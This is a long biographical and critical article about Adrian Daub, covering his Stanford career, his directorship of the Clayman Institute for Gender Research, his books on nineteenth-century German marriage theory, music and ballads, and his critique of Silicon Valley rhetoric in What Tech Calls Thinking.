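# Adrian Daub: from German literary scholar to critic of Silicon Valley

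## Education, Stanford posts and the Clayman Institute

Adrian Daub (born in Cologne in 1980) is a German literary scholar at Stanford University in California. He is a professor of comparative literature and German studies, and has directed Stanford's Michelle R. Clayman Institute for Gender Research since 2019. His academic books deal mainly with nineteenth-century German philosophy, music and literature. He also writes for newspapers and magazines in Europe and the United States about politics, universities, popular culture and the technology companies of Silicon Valley, the region around Stanford.

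His work on that last subject goes well beyond German studies. *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020), his book on the ideas underlying the tech industry, has appeared in five translations. Founders and investors in Silicon Valley talk a great deal about ideas, and historians of literature and philosophy are trained to trace where ideas come from and how they change. Gender also links his two bodies of work. In an April 2021 essay on sexism in the tech industry, summarized on The Nation's *Adrian Daub* page, he argued that assumptions about gender shape the industry's products as well as its workplaces.

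Comparative literature is the study of literature across languages, often together with philosophy, music and other arts. German studies covers the language, literature, thought and history of the German-speaking countries. In both fields, Daub works mainly on what historians call the long nineteenth century, from the French Revolution of 1789 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. His books return to two movements from the start of that period, German Idealism and German Romanticism. German Idealism is the philosophy of Kant's successors, mainly Fichte, Schelling and Hegel, in which mind or reason plays the leading part in constituting reality. German Romanticism is the literary and philosophical movement that began in the university town of Jena in the 1790s with writers such as Novalis and Friedrich Schlegel.

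### Education and academic posts

Daub earned a BA in comparative literature from Swarthmore College in 2003. He then went to the University of Pennsylvania on a five-year fellowship, earning an MA in 2004 and a PhD in 2008, both in comparative literature and literary theory. Liliane Weissberg supervised his dissertation on theories of marriage in German Idealism and Romanticism, a subject he returned to in his book *Uncivil Unions* (2012).

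Daub was publishing well before he finished his doctorate, at first mostly on the twentieth century. The list of his writings on Stanford University's *Adrian Daub* page starts in 2005 with essays on Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anticolonial revolution, including one in French for the Paris journal *Les Temps Modernes*. Articles on the philosopher Theodor Adorno followed, and then several on Hermann Nitsch, an Austrian artist notorious for performances with blood and animal carcasses. Much of this early work deals with music, including an Adorno article for the *Cambridge Opera Journal* about the opera composer Franz Schreker.

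Stanford hired Daub as an assistant professor in 2008 and promoted him to associate professor in 2013 and full professor in 2016. He held a fellowship at the Stanford Humanities Center the year before his first promotion, and in 2013 he was also a fellow at a research center for literature and culture in Berlin. From 2009 he was general editor of *Republics of Letters*, a journal on the history of knowledge, politics and the arts, and he was more briefly co-editor of the *Goethe Yearbook*. He has also directed German Studies at Stanford and a program for postdoctoral scholars named after the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation.

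When Stanford chose Daub for the Clayman Institute in 2019, he was Marta Sutton Weeks Faculty Scholar in the Humanities, a donor-funded title. By May 2024, when Stanford News published *50 years of the Clayman Institute for Gender Research* (2024), he had moved up to an endowed chair, a donor-funded professorship, as J. E. Wallace Sterling Professor in the Humanities.

Since 2022, Daub has taught courses on German philosophy and theory after 1945, car culture in Germany, travel literature and masculinity, and the LGBT history of the San Francisco Bay Area.

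In 2016, the year he became a full professor, Daub also became director of Stanford's Program in Feminist, Gender, and Sexuality Studies, which offers courses and degrees. He held the post until 2020, so he ran both the program and the Clayman Institute during his first year at the institute. The undated *Adrian Daub* page on the site of Stanford's Europe Center still lists the program among his current posts.

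### How the Clayman Institute began

The institute is older than the teaching program and helped create it. Its history starts in 1972, when the economist Myra Strober joined Stanford's Graduate School of Business as an assistant professor. She and Francine Gordon were the first two women on the school's professorial faculty. At the time, women made up less than 6 percent of Stanford's professors, according to Stanford News, and few had tenure.

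A student, Cynthia Davis, saw a local newspaper story about Strober's research on women and work and asked her to start a center for research on women. Strober answered that "assistant professors don't start research centers." A few months later two more students, Beth Garfield and Susan Heck, made the same request. Strober gave them the same answer but suggested that they all meet, and on her advice the students looked for senior allies. They found the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, one of the few women with full tenure, and James March, who had appointments in three of Stanford's schools. The resulting task force asked Strober to help set up the center, and she agreed.

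Her reception at the business school gave her a reason to want one. When she was invited to present her research on the economics of childcare, she began by saying that childcare benefits society as a whole, not only working mothers. Her colleagues shouted her down within a few sentences, and she never gave the seminar. Some of them then advised her to work on something less controversial until she had tenure. She kept working on the subject, and in 1973 she and her allies began a public lecture series, with grants from the Robert Sterling Clark Foundation and later the Ford Foundation. The audiences grew so large that she worried about violating the fire code.

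The Center for Research on Women opened in 1974 with Strober as its first director. The institute now describes the center as the first of its kind, but Stanford News counts it as the first of two, because Wellesley College in Massachusetts opened a research center on women the same year.

In 1980 the center became home to *Signs*, a leading academic journal of feminist scholarship. The center's members also advised the university on courses about women. Marilyn Yalom, the center's first research scholar, recalls in the Clayman Institute's *History* that her first list of such courses at Stanford filled the front and back of one sheet. Five years later, in 1981, the university started a Feminist Studies Program, the forerunner of the one Daub would direct.

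The center changed its name to the Institute for Research on Women and Gender in the mid-1980s. Its acting director, Judith Brown, later recalled that the concept of gender was still almost unknown at the time. The present name honors Michelle Clayman, the main donor in a campaign that raised a $10 million endowment. Stanford News dates the change to 2010.

The institute is a research center and does not grant degrees. It conducts and funds research on gender, trains students and younger scholars through fellowships and internships, and tries to bring academic work on gender to a wider public. Since its second decade, each new director has chosen a research theme. The psychologist Laura Carstensen, director from 1997, chose aging. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science who arrived in 2004, chose the role of sex and gender in science and engineering. The sociologist Shelley Correll, who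 followed in 2010, chose the stalled progress of women in universities and professional life. The institute had already studied the tech industry before Daub. During Schiebinger's term, it published *Climbing the Technical Ladder*, a study of the obstacles women face in Silicon Valley.

### The institute under Daub

Daub succeeded Correll on 1 September 2019, becoming the eleventh director and the first man in the post. In the Clayman Institute's announcement that summer, Debra Satz, the dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, cited his leadership at the Program in Feminist, Gender, and Sexuality Studies and his long record of research and teaching on marriage, sexuality and LGBTQ identity. Michelle Clayman, who chairs the institute's advisory council, added that he already knew the institute. He had been a faculty research fellow there in the 2018 academic year and had worked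 with many of its staff through the teaching program. Neither commented on his being a man, which the announcement mentions briefly near the end.

Daub chose gender-based violence and the persistence of gender inequality and related inequalities as the theme. Researchers in one project study how the COVID-19 pandemic changed violence between intimate partners and how the organizations that help victims adapted. Those in another study social media reactions to sexual violence cases, including the court battle between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard. A third group is building an archive of letters people sent to public figures who had spoken about sexual harassment or violence. He hired a research associate to involve undergraduates as collaborators in every stage of this work and to support those who find the material distressing.

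The institute's best-documented study from these years is about how non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and forced arbitration affect people who have suffered harassment or discrimination at work. An NDA binds the signer to silence about specified matters. A forced arbitration clause in an employment contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no right of appeal. Both keep workplace complaints out of public view. The institute released the report on 16 July 2024 with Lift Our Voices, an advocacy group that campaigns against both practices. Ariel Lam Chan, a doctoral student in sociology, was the lead author, with Bethany Nichols, Alison Dahl Crossley and Daub as co-authors.

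The researchers interviewed 23 employees about how they came to sign their agreements and what happened to them afterwards. The Clayman Institute reported that many of the agreements were so vague and broad that employees did not know what they could still say, and that companies used this uncertainty to press them into settlements. The silence also extended to their private lives. One participant, already "devastated", described wanting to speak out and being reminded of the signature.

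Interviews like these are good evidence of how an NDA affects the person bound by it, but much weaker evidence of how often companies abuse such agreements. The team found participants through flyers, professional networks and community organizations, and with help from Lift Our Voices, whose co-founder Gretchen Carlson sits on the institute's advisory council. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to come forward. The institute called the misuse "widespread" in its announcement, but 23 accounts are too few to show that. The researchers asked for more research and better data, and planned further interviews and publication in academic journals.

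Fellowships remain a large part of the institute's work. By its fiftieth year it counted 171 current and former faculty research fellows, and 114 postdoctoral fellows and graduate students finishing dissertations. Those totals include fellows from well before Daub's time, since Schiebinger started the faculty program. The institute also offers a summer internship in memory of Susan Heck, one of the students who pressed Strober to act.

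The institute marked the anniversary throughout 2024, beginning on 25 January with a lecture by Anita Hill, the lawyer who in 1991 accused the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas of sexual harassment. Hill also spoke with Daub on stage. Later the institute published a commemorative issue of its magazine, *upRising*, and a former intern produced an online exhibit on feminist and queer communities at Stanford. Daub told Stanford News that the campus and the world had changed a good deal since 1974 but that "the problems persist", and that young researchers now had to deal with challenges much older than they were.

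Much of what Daub has added is for people outside the university. In October 2019, a month after taking office, he launched Clayman Conversations, a series of public discussions that moved online during the pandemic. Its topics have included the criminalization of pregnancy and the campaign against drag performance. He also started Gender and the Pandemic, a writing project on the unequal effects of COVID-19.

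In 2020 Daub started his first podcast, *The Feminist Present*, with Laura Goode, who works in Stanford's public humanities program. They interview feminist writers, scholars and activists. In 2023 he began a second, *In Bed With the Right*, with Moira Donegan, a newspaper columnist and the institute's writer-in-residence. They and their guests critique right-wing ideas about gender, sex and sexuality and discuss how those ideas shape society now. The subject is close to Daub's scholarship. As a historian of German theories of marriage, he had long studied what people believed about sex and the family and what they used those beliefs to justify.

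Daub still leads the institute. The university's *Endowed Positions at Stanford* listed him as director in 2026, and the institute has named no successor.

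## His books on German philosophy, music and literature

Daub has published five academic books centered on the long nineteenth century, starting with a German-language study of piano duets in 2009. He typically follows one form or idea, such as marriage or the ballad, through philosophy, art and home life, and asks what social arrangement it made seem natural. This description fits his first two books closely but the later ones less exactly, because in those he often finds writers using an old form to question the social arrangements of their own day.

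### Theories of marriage from Kant to Nietzsche

Daub's dissertation became his second book, *Uncivil Unions* (Daub, 2012). In 2009 its working subtitle still limited the project to early Idealism and Jena Romanticism between 1794 and 1801, according to Entitled Opinions' *Adrian Daub on the Metaphysics of Misogyny* (2009), the page for an episode of a Stanford radio program. The published book runs from Kant to Nietzsche. Daub asks why so many German thinkers around 1800 tried to justify marriage by metaphysics alone, that is, by reasoning about the basic structure of mind and reality, without relying on theology, biology or common sense. He also reads novelists, including Sophie Mereau and Jean Paul, whose hero in *Siebenkäs* fakes his own death to escape his marriage.

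These thinkers needed a theory because the old justifications for marriage were failing. The churches were losing control of marriage in the German lands, and the states had only begun to take it over. In 1783 two writers in a Berlin monthly quarreled over whether the clergy should go on performing weddings. One of them, Johann Friedrich Zöllner, asked in a footnote what "enlightenment" meant, and Sabourin (2025), in *Kant on Marriage*, recalls that Kant wrote his essay on enlightenment in reply. Daub adds a biographical reason in a HuffPost opinion piece, *What "Traditional Marriage" Could Teach Rick Santorum*. The Romantics, he writes, were the first German philosophers to marry and the first to divorce. The first claim is exaggerated, since the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn married in 1762. But Mendelssohn's daughter Dorothea did divorce, and later married Friedrich Schlegel, and Daub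 gives the couple a chapter.

The others reacted against Kant's account of marriage, which he defined as a union of a man and a woman for "lifelong possession of each other's sexual attributes." Kant held that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, but he thought that in sex each partner uses the other as an object for pleasure and becomes an object in turn. He believed marriage solved this problem because each spouse acquires the other and so gets himself or herself back. Sabourin points out that Kant left procreation out of the definition, and that he wanted spouses to share their property as well, since otherwise the exchange would not be equal.

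The Idealists and Romantics accepted that marriage was partly a contract but thought it was much more than that. They wanted love and marriage to coincide completely, but love belongs to two particular people and may pass, while marriage is a public institution with general rules. As Venkataraman (2017) recounts in *The Nature of Marriage in the Ethical Standpoint of Kierkegaard's Either/Or*, Daub explains that they argued a priori, meaning independently of experience, because history and anthropology could not prove such a match. In the usual version of the argument, husband and wife are parts of an original whole that marriage restores, whereas a contract creates something new between two people who remain separate.

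Fichte came closest to making the argument work. He starts from consciousness, in which the mind (the "I") faces a world that seems merely given to it (the "Not-I"). Both belong to a single Absolute I, and the mind's task is to shape the given world by its own laws until nothing foreign remains. Nobody can finish that task, but it sets the direction of rational life, so being rational means being active.

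He then applies this to sex. Borrowing Aristotle's idea that the male gives form to female matter, Fichte treats the man as active and the woman as passive. He holds that a rational being cannot make passivity its goal, so a woman who sought sexual satisfaction for its own sake would lose her dignity, though a man would not. Yet he also holds that the two are equal as moral beings, and that nature requires them to have children. He decides that love must resolve this by turning the woman's passivity into activity. A woman who loves gives herself freely, so her surrender is something she does. It has to be complete and permanent, because a woman who expected her love to end would have to admit that she had only been satisfying a drive.

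The man responds at first with what Fichte calls magnanimity, not love, when he sees a free person entrust herself wholly to him. He discovers her wishes and carries them out as if they were his own. She looks for his hidden wishes in return, until each is satisfied only when the other is. Their two wills become one, much as the I absorbs the Not-I.

Fichte's view that feeling rather than a ceremony makes a marriage had some liberal consequences. He thought the wedding mainly records the woman's free consent, and that the state must stop parents from pushing their daughters into marriage. He also thought that when love or magnanimity dies, the marriage is already over, and the state should simply register the divorce. But by the same reasoning, the wife has given up her will to her husband, so the state no longer treats her as a separate legal person, and he acts for her in public.

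Daub finds Fichte's argument weakest where it moves from consciousness to sex. Fichte pairs the man with the I and the woman with the Not-I without observing any men and women, and he never makes clear what it would mean for a man to "form" a woman. He seems to have wanted a theory of marriage that fit his system. The tender, symmetrical relationship he describes therefore rests on what Daub calls a "natural relation that is explicitly unequal." Daub's method is most effective here because he can show exactly where Fichte turns an ordinary household hierarchy into a fact about the mind.

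Kant's contract looks better in this light. Sabourin considers the equality Kant required between spouses a real innovation, though Kant did not extend it to women's position outside the household. Daub, by contrast, calls Kant's definition "notorious" in his HuffPost piece and praises the Romantic generation for its open-mindedness. He concedes that much of what they wrote about sex now seems outdated, but he discusses Fichte's views on divorce without mentioning what became of the wife.

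According to Daub, Fichte set the problem for the next generation, including Novalis, the Schlegels and Hegel. They took from him the idea that a couple comes before its two members, and that neither family nor church may interfere with it. But they thought protecting a woman's dignity was too weak a reason for marriage. They also had to explain how a couple could have a will of its own and still leave room for the wills of the two people in it. Hegel made ethical love the basis of marriage and the family, and through them of the state. Huang's *The Conceptions of Love and Marriage in German Idealism and Romanticism* examines the deadlocks in Hegel's account.

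Daub concludes that in this tradition love gives itself a law, meaning that the couple makes the rules of its own bond. Divorce is as much a part of this idea as marriage, since a union that depends on feeling has to be intended to last for life and still be able to end. He thinks many people have absorbed these ideas without knowing it, through thinkers as different as Freud and Herbert Marcuse. He aimed the HuffPost piece at politicians like Santorum, an opponent of same-sex marriage, who appeal to a single "traditional marriage." Daub replies that the Western tradition is mostly one of disagreement.

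In endorsements quoted by the University of Chicago Press, the historian Gerald Izenberg praised Daub's command of very difficult philosophy, and Richard Eldridge of Swarthmore, Daub's old college, called *Uncivil Unions* original and scrupulously argued. Publishers collect such comments to sell books, so they count for little. Venkataraman's article is better evidence of how scholars have used the book. He relies on Daub throughout his account of Fichte, then applies that account to a dispute about Kierkegaard. The philosopher Michelle Kosch had argued that Fichte was the model for Judge William, the defender of marriage in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*. Venkataraman answers that the judge differs from Fichte on marriage, because the judge does not think that husband and wife are restoring an earlier whole.

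### Piano duets and Wagner's heirs

Daub's first book, published in German in 2009 and in English as *Four-Handed Monsters* in 2014, is about why people attached so much meaning to two players sharing a piano. Nietzsche, who composed for four hands, wrote that such pieces "may be taken as a divining rod for a good marriage." Before recordings, anyone who wanted to hear a Beethoven symphony had to wait for a concert or play an arrangement at home, and two players could play far more of the orchestra's parts than one. Publishers sold huge numbers of four-hand arrangements to the growing middle class.

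The players also sat very close together. In Stanford Arts' *Stanford scholar reveals the surprising cultural history of four-hand piano playing*, Daub called the duet a "safe space" for touching at a time when that was unusual. Some composers wrote parts in which the players' hands overlapped. Schumann recommended duets for reveries with one's beloved, "provided she plays the piano," and Thackeray wrote wistfully of hands crossing and heads getting "so close." Others were uneasy. The narrator of *David Copperfield*, watching two women play together, begins to doubt the innocence of one of them. The Austrian writer Arthur Schnitzler regularly played duets with his mother and wrote such a scene into a story, but cut it before publication.

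In *Four-Handed Monsters* and an essay for the American Musicological Society, Daub describes a public that could not decide whether four-hand piano playing was serious or frivolous, private or public, art or labor. The critic Eduard Hanslick compared it to marriage in one place and to playing cards in another. Daub connects the uncertainty about labor with the market, since the large number of arrangements tied duets to commerce more closely than other music played at home. The duet could also stand for a political order. Hans Moldenhauer, a music scholar exiled from Nazi Germany, wrote in 1950 that dictatorial practices had no place in duet playing.

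Daub gathered his evidence from novels, memoirs, letters and digital databases. Much of it consists of brief scenes because, he explains, four-hand playing was too ordinary for people to discuss at length. His collection is therefore stronger on what writers imagined about duets than on what most players felt. Heather Hadlock, a musicologist at Stanford, welcomed *Four-Handed Monsters* because scholars had long dismissed arrangements as having little artistic or historical value. Thomas Christensen, who had himself published on four-hand arrangements, praised it in an endorsement as the history of a "long-neglected and much-maligned medium."

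The idea of a complete union returns in Daub's book on opera, *Tristan's Shadow* (Daub, 2013). Richard Wagner wanted to combine music, poetry, acting and staging into a single whole, which he called a *Gesamtkunstwerk*, or total work of art. He also had odd theories about sex, including one about the erotic power of sound. *Tristan's Shadow* treats these theories and the total work of art as parts of one project. Both appear in *Tristan und Isolde*, where the lovers long to dissolve into each other, much as the separate arts are supposed to do. Wagner also treated a social arrangement, the division between the sexes, as a metaphysical fact.

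Most of *Tristan's Shadow* concerns composers who came after Wagner, including Richard Strauss, Alexander Zemlinsky and Franz Schreker. Daub argues that they tried in vain for decades to get free of Wagner's ideas. His cases are often quite specific, such as marriage in the operas of Eugen d'Albert or redheaded characters in the works of Wagner and two later composers. He had written about the redheads in a 2010 article as a test of whether the total work of art held together at all. In his endorsement of the book, the musicologist Lawrence Kramer agreed that Wagner had set goals that later German opera could neither reach nor avoid.

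### Dynasties and ballads

In a chapter on opera, Daub wrote about dynasty in the works of Wagner's son Siegfried, and he later wrote a book on the subject. After the French Revolution, educated Germans increasingly thought of the family as a married couple and their children, bound by love. The dynasty, a line of descent that passes down property, names and authority over generations, seemed to belong to the old regime. In *The Dynastic Imagination*, Daub (2021) argues that writers kept thinking in dynastic terms anyway, and in time used the dynasty to criticize the nuclear family as conservative and confined to the present. He follows the idea through the work of Wagner, Freud and early feminists, among others. The poet Stefan George used it to imagine a line of succession among men that did not depend on marriage or birth.

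So the older idea made the newer family look less natural, nearly the reverse of what Fichte's metaphysics did for marriage. Some writers attacked both kinds of family authority. The feminist Louise Dittmar took the old comparison of a king to a father, once used to justify absolute monarchy, and concluded that neither had a right to rule.

The historian Mary Jo Maynes (2023), reviewing *The Dynastic Imagination* in *Central European History*, found the individual readings "provocative and insightful" and accepted the main claim that dynasty pervaded German writing throughout the century. She also warned that historians of the family might find the book frustrating. Daub says at the outset that he is not writing about "real families," and he studies dynasty as an idea rather than a practice. Most of his authors are German men. He puts the women together in a single chapter, and Émile Zola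 is the only foreign writer he discusses at length. These limits are substantial, particularly because Daub suggests that Western societies may be deluding themselves when they claim to have left dynasties behind. To show that, he would need evidence about inheritance and wealth as well as literature. The reviewer for *Modern Language Quarterly* called the book "pathbreaking."

Daub's next book, *What the Ballad Knows* (2022), is about ballads, poems that tell a dramatic story in simple rhymes, often with a ghost or another supernatural visitor. In nineteenth-century Germany, schoolteachers made children memorize ballads, sometimes as a punishment. Actors recited them for extra income, mothers sang children to sleep with them, and manufacturers put scenes from them on china. Women composers set them to music to claim a place among recognized composers. Daub uses this range of settings to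 question the genre's reputation as an authentic product of the German spirit. He had been working on the subject for a decade, beginning with an article in the *German Quarterly* on memorizing ballads.

Well-known authors such as Goethe and Schiller wrote many ballads for a modern book market, though readers commonly took ballads to be relics of an old oral culture of bards and peasants. Daub compares the poems to new clothes sold with a worn look, and says their authors did not mean "to fool anyone." By looking old, the ballad helped a modern nation look old too. But individual ballads often mocked or undermined that fiction, and Daub gives this as much weight as the genre's usefulness to nationalists.

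Jakob Norberg (2024), reviewing *What the Ballad Knows*, also for *Central European History*, called it "impressively erudite and entertaining" but doubted how much readers can learn from the comparison between ballad and nation. Scholars have often shown that national traditions are recent inventions, but people have stayed attached to their nations. Daub's study, full of Goethe, Heine and Fontane, ends up supporting a version of the national culture he treats so skeptically. His findings strengthen the objection, because if nineteenth-century audiences could tell that the ballads were new and loved them anyway, pointing out their age to modern readers is unlikely to change much.

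### The James Bond songs

Daub had already taken a similar approach to pop music. In *The James Bond Songs* (2015), he and Charles Kronengold, a musicologist at Stanford, examined the title songs of the Bond films from the 1960s onward. They chose these songs because they have to sound current enough to sell and still sound like Bond. That makes them useful for tracking changes in attitudes to work and money since the Second World War, the period the book's subtitle calls "late capitalism."

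In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars spy history of capitalist culture in Bond film songs* (2015), Daub described how the songs' portrayal of work changed. In the 1960s, work is a way to change oneself. In the 1970s it is a job, and by the 1980s "you hope nobody notices that you're totally unqualified to do it." The book also covers what sociologists call affective labor, the part of a job that consists of showing feeling, such as a waiter's smile. According to a story that may not be true, Tom Jones held the last note of "Thunderball" so long that he passed out. Kronengold argues that listeners value the song partly because they believe the effort took a toll on him.

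Reviewers liked the detail more than the economics. The composer and broadcaster Andrew Ford (2015), in *Anthems of late capitalism*, called the book "fascinating, shrewd and often quite funny." He was drawn to its account of how old-fashioned the songs were from the start, with harmonies closer to Frank Sinatra's than to the Beatles' and a structure like that of a love ballad or murder ballad. He treated its larger thesis, that the Bond series resembles modern capitalism in existing only to keep going, rather lightly. PopMatters' *On the Artifice, Ostentatiousness and Camp in James Bond Songs* credited the book with bringing Bond songs to the attention of pop music studies, but found the subject too shapeless to hold together well. With only about two dozen songs over half a century, a few choices by producers or singers could account for much of the pattern Daub describes.

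In October 2015, Daub and Kronengold (2015) also wrote about one of the songs, Madonna's "Die Another Day," for Longreads, a website for long nonfiction. Pop critics had found the song too synthetic, and dance-music fans had found it too commercial.

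## How he came to write about Silicon Valley

Daub started thinking about the tech industry when some of his smartest students took jobs in it around 2012 and 2013, he recalled in a podcast episode released in May, Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026). He understood the appeal of the salaries in such an expensive region. But the students also expected to do good by joining these companies, and their naivete shocked him. "I thought I taught you better than that," he remembers thinking. He wanted to know why intelligent people found the industry's promises so convincing.

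Within a few years many of the same students had become disillusioned. They came back and told him what was going on inside the companies, and friends in the industry did the same. Daub used these conversations as leads rather than as formal interviews. He would look into a founder or a fashionable idea they had mentioned, and what he found often became a newspaper article. Public opinion was turning as well. Daub dates the change to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Until then, he says, people had widely assumed that Silicon Valley did things better and that everyone else should learn from it.

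He wrote for publications in Europe and the United States. Frankfurt Rights' *Was das Valley denken nennt*, a listing for the German edition of his first English-language book on tech, mentions the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* and the Swiss *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Macmillan's *What Tech Calls Thinking*, his American publisher's page for the book, adds *The New Republic*, *n+1* and the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, among others. In 2016 he published *Pop Up Nation*, a collection of German-language essays on Silicon Valley.

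That collection broadly supports his recollection, though it cannot confirm the exact years. Daub says he began writing *What Tech Calls Thinking* in 2018 or 2019, at least two years after he published the collection, his earlier book on the region. The collection also came out before the scandal he treats as the turning point. His account has stayed consistent. On the radio program Philosophy Talk, whose hosts teach at Stanford, he said in *The Rhetoric of Big Tech* (2021) that *What Tech Calls Thinking* grew out of conversations with "starry-eyed" students. He wrote it for them, he said, but they became more critical as he worked, and he ended up learning from those who had gone into tech.

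Daub was also writing about companies near his employer, Stanford, which had to some extent created Silicon Valley. He said on the program that Silicon Valley is where it is because of Stanford and the Department of Defense's investments.

### An editor's request and a joke about Heidegger

*What Tech Calls Thinking* began when an editor asked Daub for an intellectual history of Silicon Valley. He replied that he didn't think anyone could write one. An intellectual history follows people who read other thinkers and do something with their ideas, and he felt that the label would give tech leaders too much dignity. In his telling, they had taken in a third of some book while riding an exercise bike, then fitted its buzzwords into a private mythology. He offered to write about that instead. FSG Originals, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published the 160-page book in October 2020, in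 a series of four short books on the tech industry produced with the technology magazine *Logic*.

The title *What Tech Calls Thinking* plays on Martin Heidegger's *Was heißt Denken?*, usually translated as *What Is Called Thinking?* The German verb *heißen* can mean both "to be called" and "to call upon," so Heidegger is asking both what thinking is and what summons people to think. Daub's version turns the question into a dig at how the tech industry uses the word "thinking." He suspects that he is the only person who really appreciated the joke. It is mostly lost in the German edition, whose title uses *nennen*, "to name," instead of *heißen*.

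He insists on the word "calls" in the book's title for a more serious reason. People sometimes introduced the book as an account of how tech thinks, which he says he neither wanted to write nor knew how to. He was studying what prominent founders and investors present to the public as thinking. On Philosophy Talk he said it was "not a book of sociology," because he had not asked ordinary Google employees for their opinions. Some of the best criticism he found while writing it came from inside the companies. Years later, in Gazetteer SF's *Adrian Daub knows what tech wants from politics*, he said he was attempting a "literary analysis" of the industry's stories about itself.

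### Seven borrowed ideas

Daub opens by calling Silicon Valley "a place that likes to pretend its ideas don't have any history." In a passage that City Journal (2020) quotes, he writes that these ideas are "not wrong" but let powerful people draw distinctions where there is no real difference and blur differences that matter politically. When a ride-hailing company calls its drivers contractors, for example, only the word separates them from employees. Similarly, a social media company avoids a publisher's responsibilities by describing itself as a mere distributor of what its users post. Daub thinks such language protects profits and spares the people who use it some discomfort about class, race and gender.

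On Philosophy Talk he called the wider effect "imaginative capture." He modeled the term on regulatory capture, in which a company gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. In imaginative capture, the industry changes what the public values, so that its own conduct seems harmless or obvious. People then accept that a product is too new for the old rules, or that nobody can do much to stop it. Daub wanted readers to see that they could still decide how to regulate, limit or support these companies. He did not want them to delete their Facebook accounts.

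The book has seven chapters, on dropping out, content, genius, communication, desire, disruption and failure. Daub connects dropping out with Timothy Leary, the psychologist who in the 1960s urged young people to take LSD and leave conventional institutions. The tech founder who quits college retains some of that glamour. But people who tell Mark Zuckerberg's story always mention that he left Harvard, which gives him the prestige both of getting in and of not needing the degree, and they leave out the family money that makes dropping out safe.

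Daub had expected the counterculture to be hostile to business. While writing, he learned from the work of his Stanford colleague Fred Turner that its Northern California branch mainly distrusted government, the army and the universities, and was fairly comfortable with companies, particularly small ones. This history changes the argument, because it makes the passage from commune to startup less of a betrayal than it first appears.

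To explain how the tech industry thinks about content, Daub turns to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who wrote that "the medium is the message." If the medium matters most, the people who build a platform do the important work, and those who fill it with words and pictures hardly count. *The Shallowness of What Tech Calls Thinking* (Seidel, 2021) describes Daub's example of the Yelp reviewers who sued the company, arguing that they were in effect its employees. The tech press mocked them, although without reviews Yelp would have had nothing to show. Daub also notes that Twitter gladly took credit for the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square in 2011 but treated Nazis on the site as somebody else's problem.

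The chapter on genius is about Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated exceptional individuals and despised the mediocre majority. Daub thinks the industry has made her easier to like by giving her a relaxed Californian look, even though she hated hippies. In the chapter on communication, he argues that social media companies profit from engagement of any kind, so a troll who provokes strangers uses the service much as its design encourages.

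The theorist René Girard held that people learn what to want by copying each other, and that groups in conflict turn on a scapegoat. His best-known admirer in tech is the investor Peter Thiel. Josh Landy, a host of Philosophy Talk, had argued in an essay that copying cannot explain all desire. Daub accepted this and asked why anyone would want to believe otherwise. He suggests that Girard's theory may be closest to literally true for a few men in their twenties founding a startup together. If they take it as a truth about everyone, they have no reason to be curious about people unlike themselves. The idea of the scapegoat is also useful to them, because it can make a chief executive facing justified criticism look like a victim.

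When entrepreneurs talk about failure, they quote Samuel Beckett's phrase "fail better" as encouragement, though it comes from one of his bleakest late works. Asked what question he would put to a tech executive before a congressional committee, Daub said he would ask someone from Uber how much room its drivers have to fail better. A programmer can learn from a mistake, but a driver whose rating drops too far loses access to the app.

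### Disruption, from Marx to Uber

Disruption is the tech industry's word for overturning an established business or institution with a new product. Daub says the word appeals to people because it "resonates well with our experience of capitalism." Most have seen shops close and jobs vanish, so it seems to describe something they already know.

The idea of disruption is much older than the tech industry. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels described capitalism as a system that can survive only by constantly overturning its own ways of producing things. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter developed this idea in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He called the process "creative destruction," in which new products and methods ruin the firms that depend on old ones, and living standards rise over time. The Australian magazine *Overland* quotes another of his phrases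 for it, a "perennial gale." In the 1990s the business scholar Clayton Christensen used "disruptive" more narrowly, for a cheap or simple product that starts at the bottom of a market, or with people nobody else is serving, and then moves up until it displaces the leading firms.

Marx thought the upheaval would end in revolution. Schumpeter admired capitalism but expected it to give way to socialism, partly because of its own success. As the idea became a slogan, the tech industry kept the idea of upheaval but stopped asking where it leads. Daub sees a further change in Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things." People had long accepted that economic change was hard to stop, but in his reading the motto makes speeding it up a moral duty.

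On Philosophy Talk, Daub said the slogan also casts the disrupter as a plucky underdog and whoever is disrupted as a big, bad monopolist. He doesn't mind that story when it's told about Blockbuster, the video rental chain that lost out to Netflix, but he objects when it's told about a neighborhood laundromat or a bookstore. He would also like to ask executives how disruption has affected them personally, since it always seems to happen to other people.

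Daub claims that disruption mostly rearranges what already exists, and his main example is Uber, which Publishers Weekly cites in its favorable review of *What Tech Calls Thinking*. He argues that Uber left the experience of hailing a cab much as it was and got rid of "steady jobs, unions, and anyone other than Uber making money." This is too strong, since passengers who could never find a cab did notice a difference, and many American taxi drivers were already independent contractors who leased their cars. His doubt that the word "disruption" fits Uber is better supported. Christensen himself denied in 2015 that Uber was disruptive in his sense of the word, because it began with people who already took taxis.

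Daub got a better illustration in November 2020, a few weeks after the book appeared, when California voters passed Proposition 22, which let companies like Uber and Lyft keep treating their drivers as contractors. The companies spent more than $181 million on the campaign, and one Lyft advertisement used a recording of Maya Angelou reading her poetry. Daub pointed out that the companies had presented themselves as David and taxi drivers as Goliath.

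Seidel applied the argument to a case from early 2021. Philadelphia had entrusted part of its COVID-19 vaccination program to a group led by Andrei Doroshin, a 22-year-old graduate student with no background in healthcare, who boasted that his organization did not think like a traditional medical institution. The effort collapsed. Seidel believes the prestige of disruption helps explain why the city trusted Doroshin. That is plausible, but officials may have chosen his group simply because they needed vaccination sites quickly.

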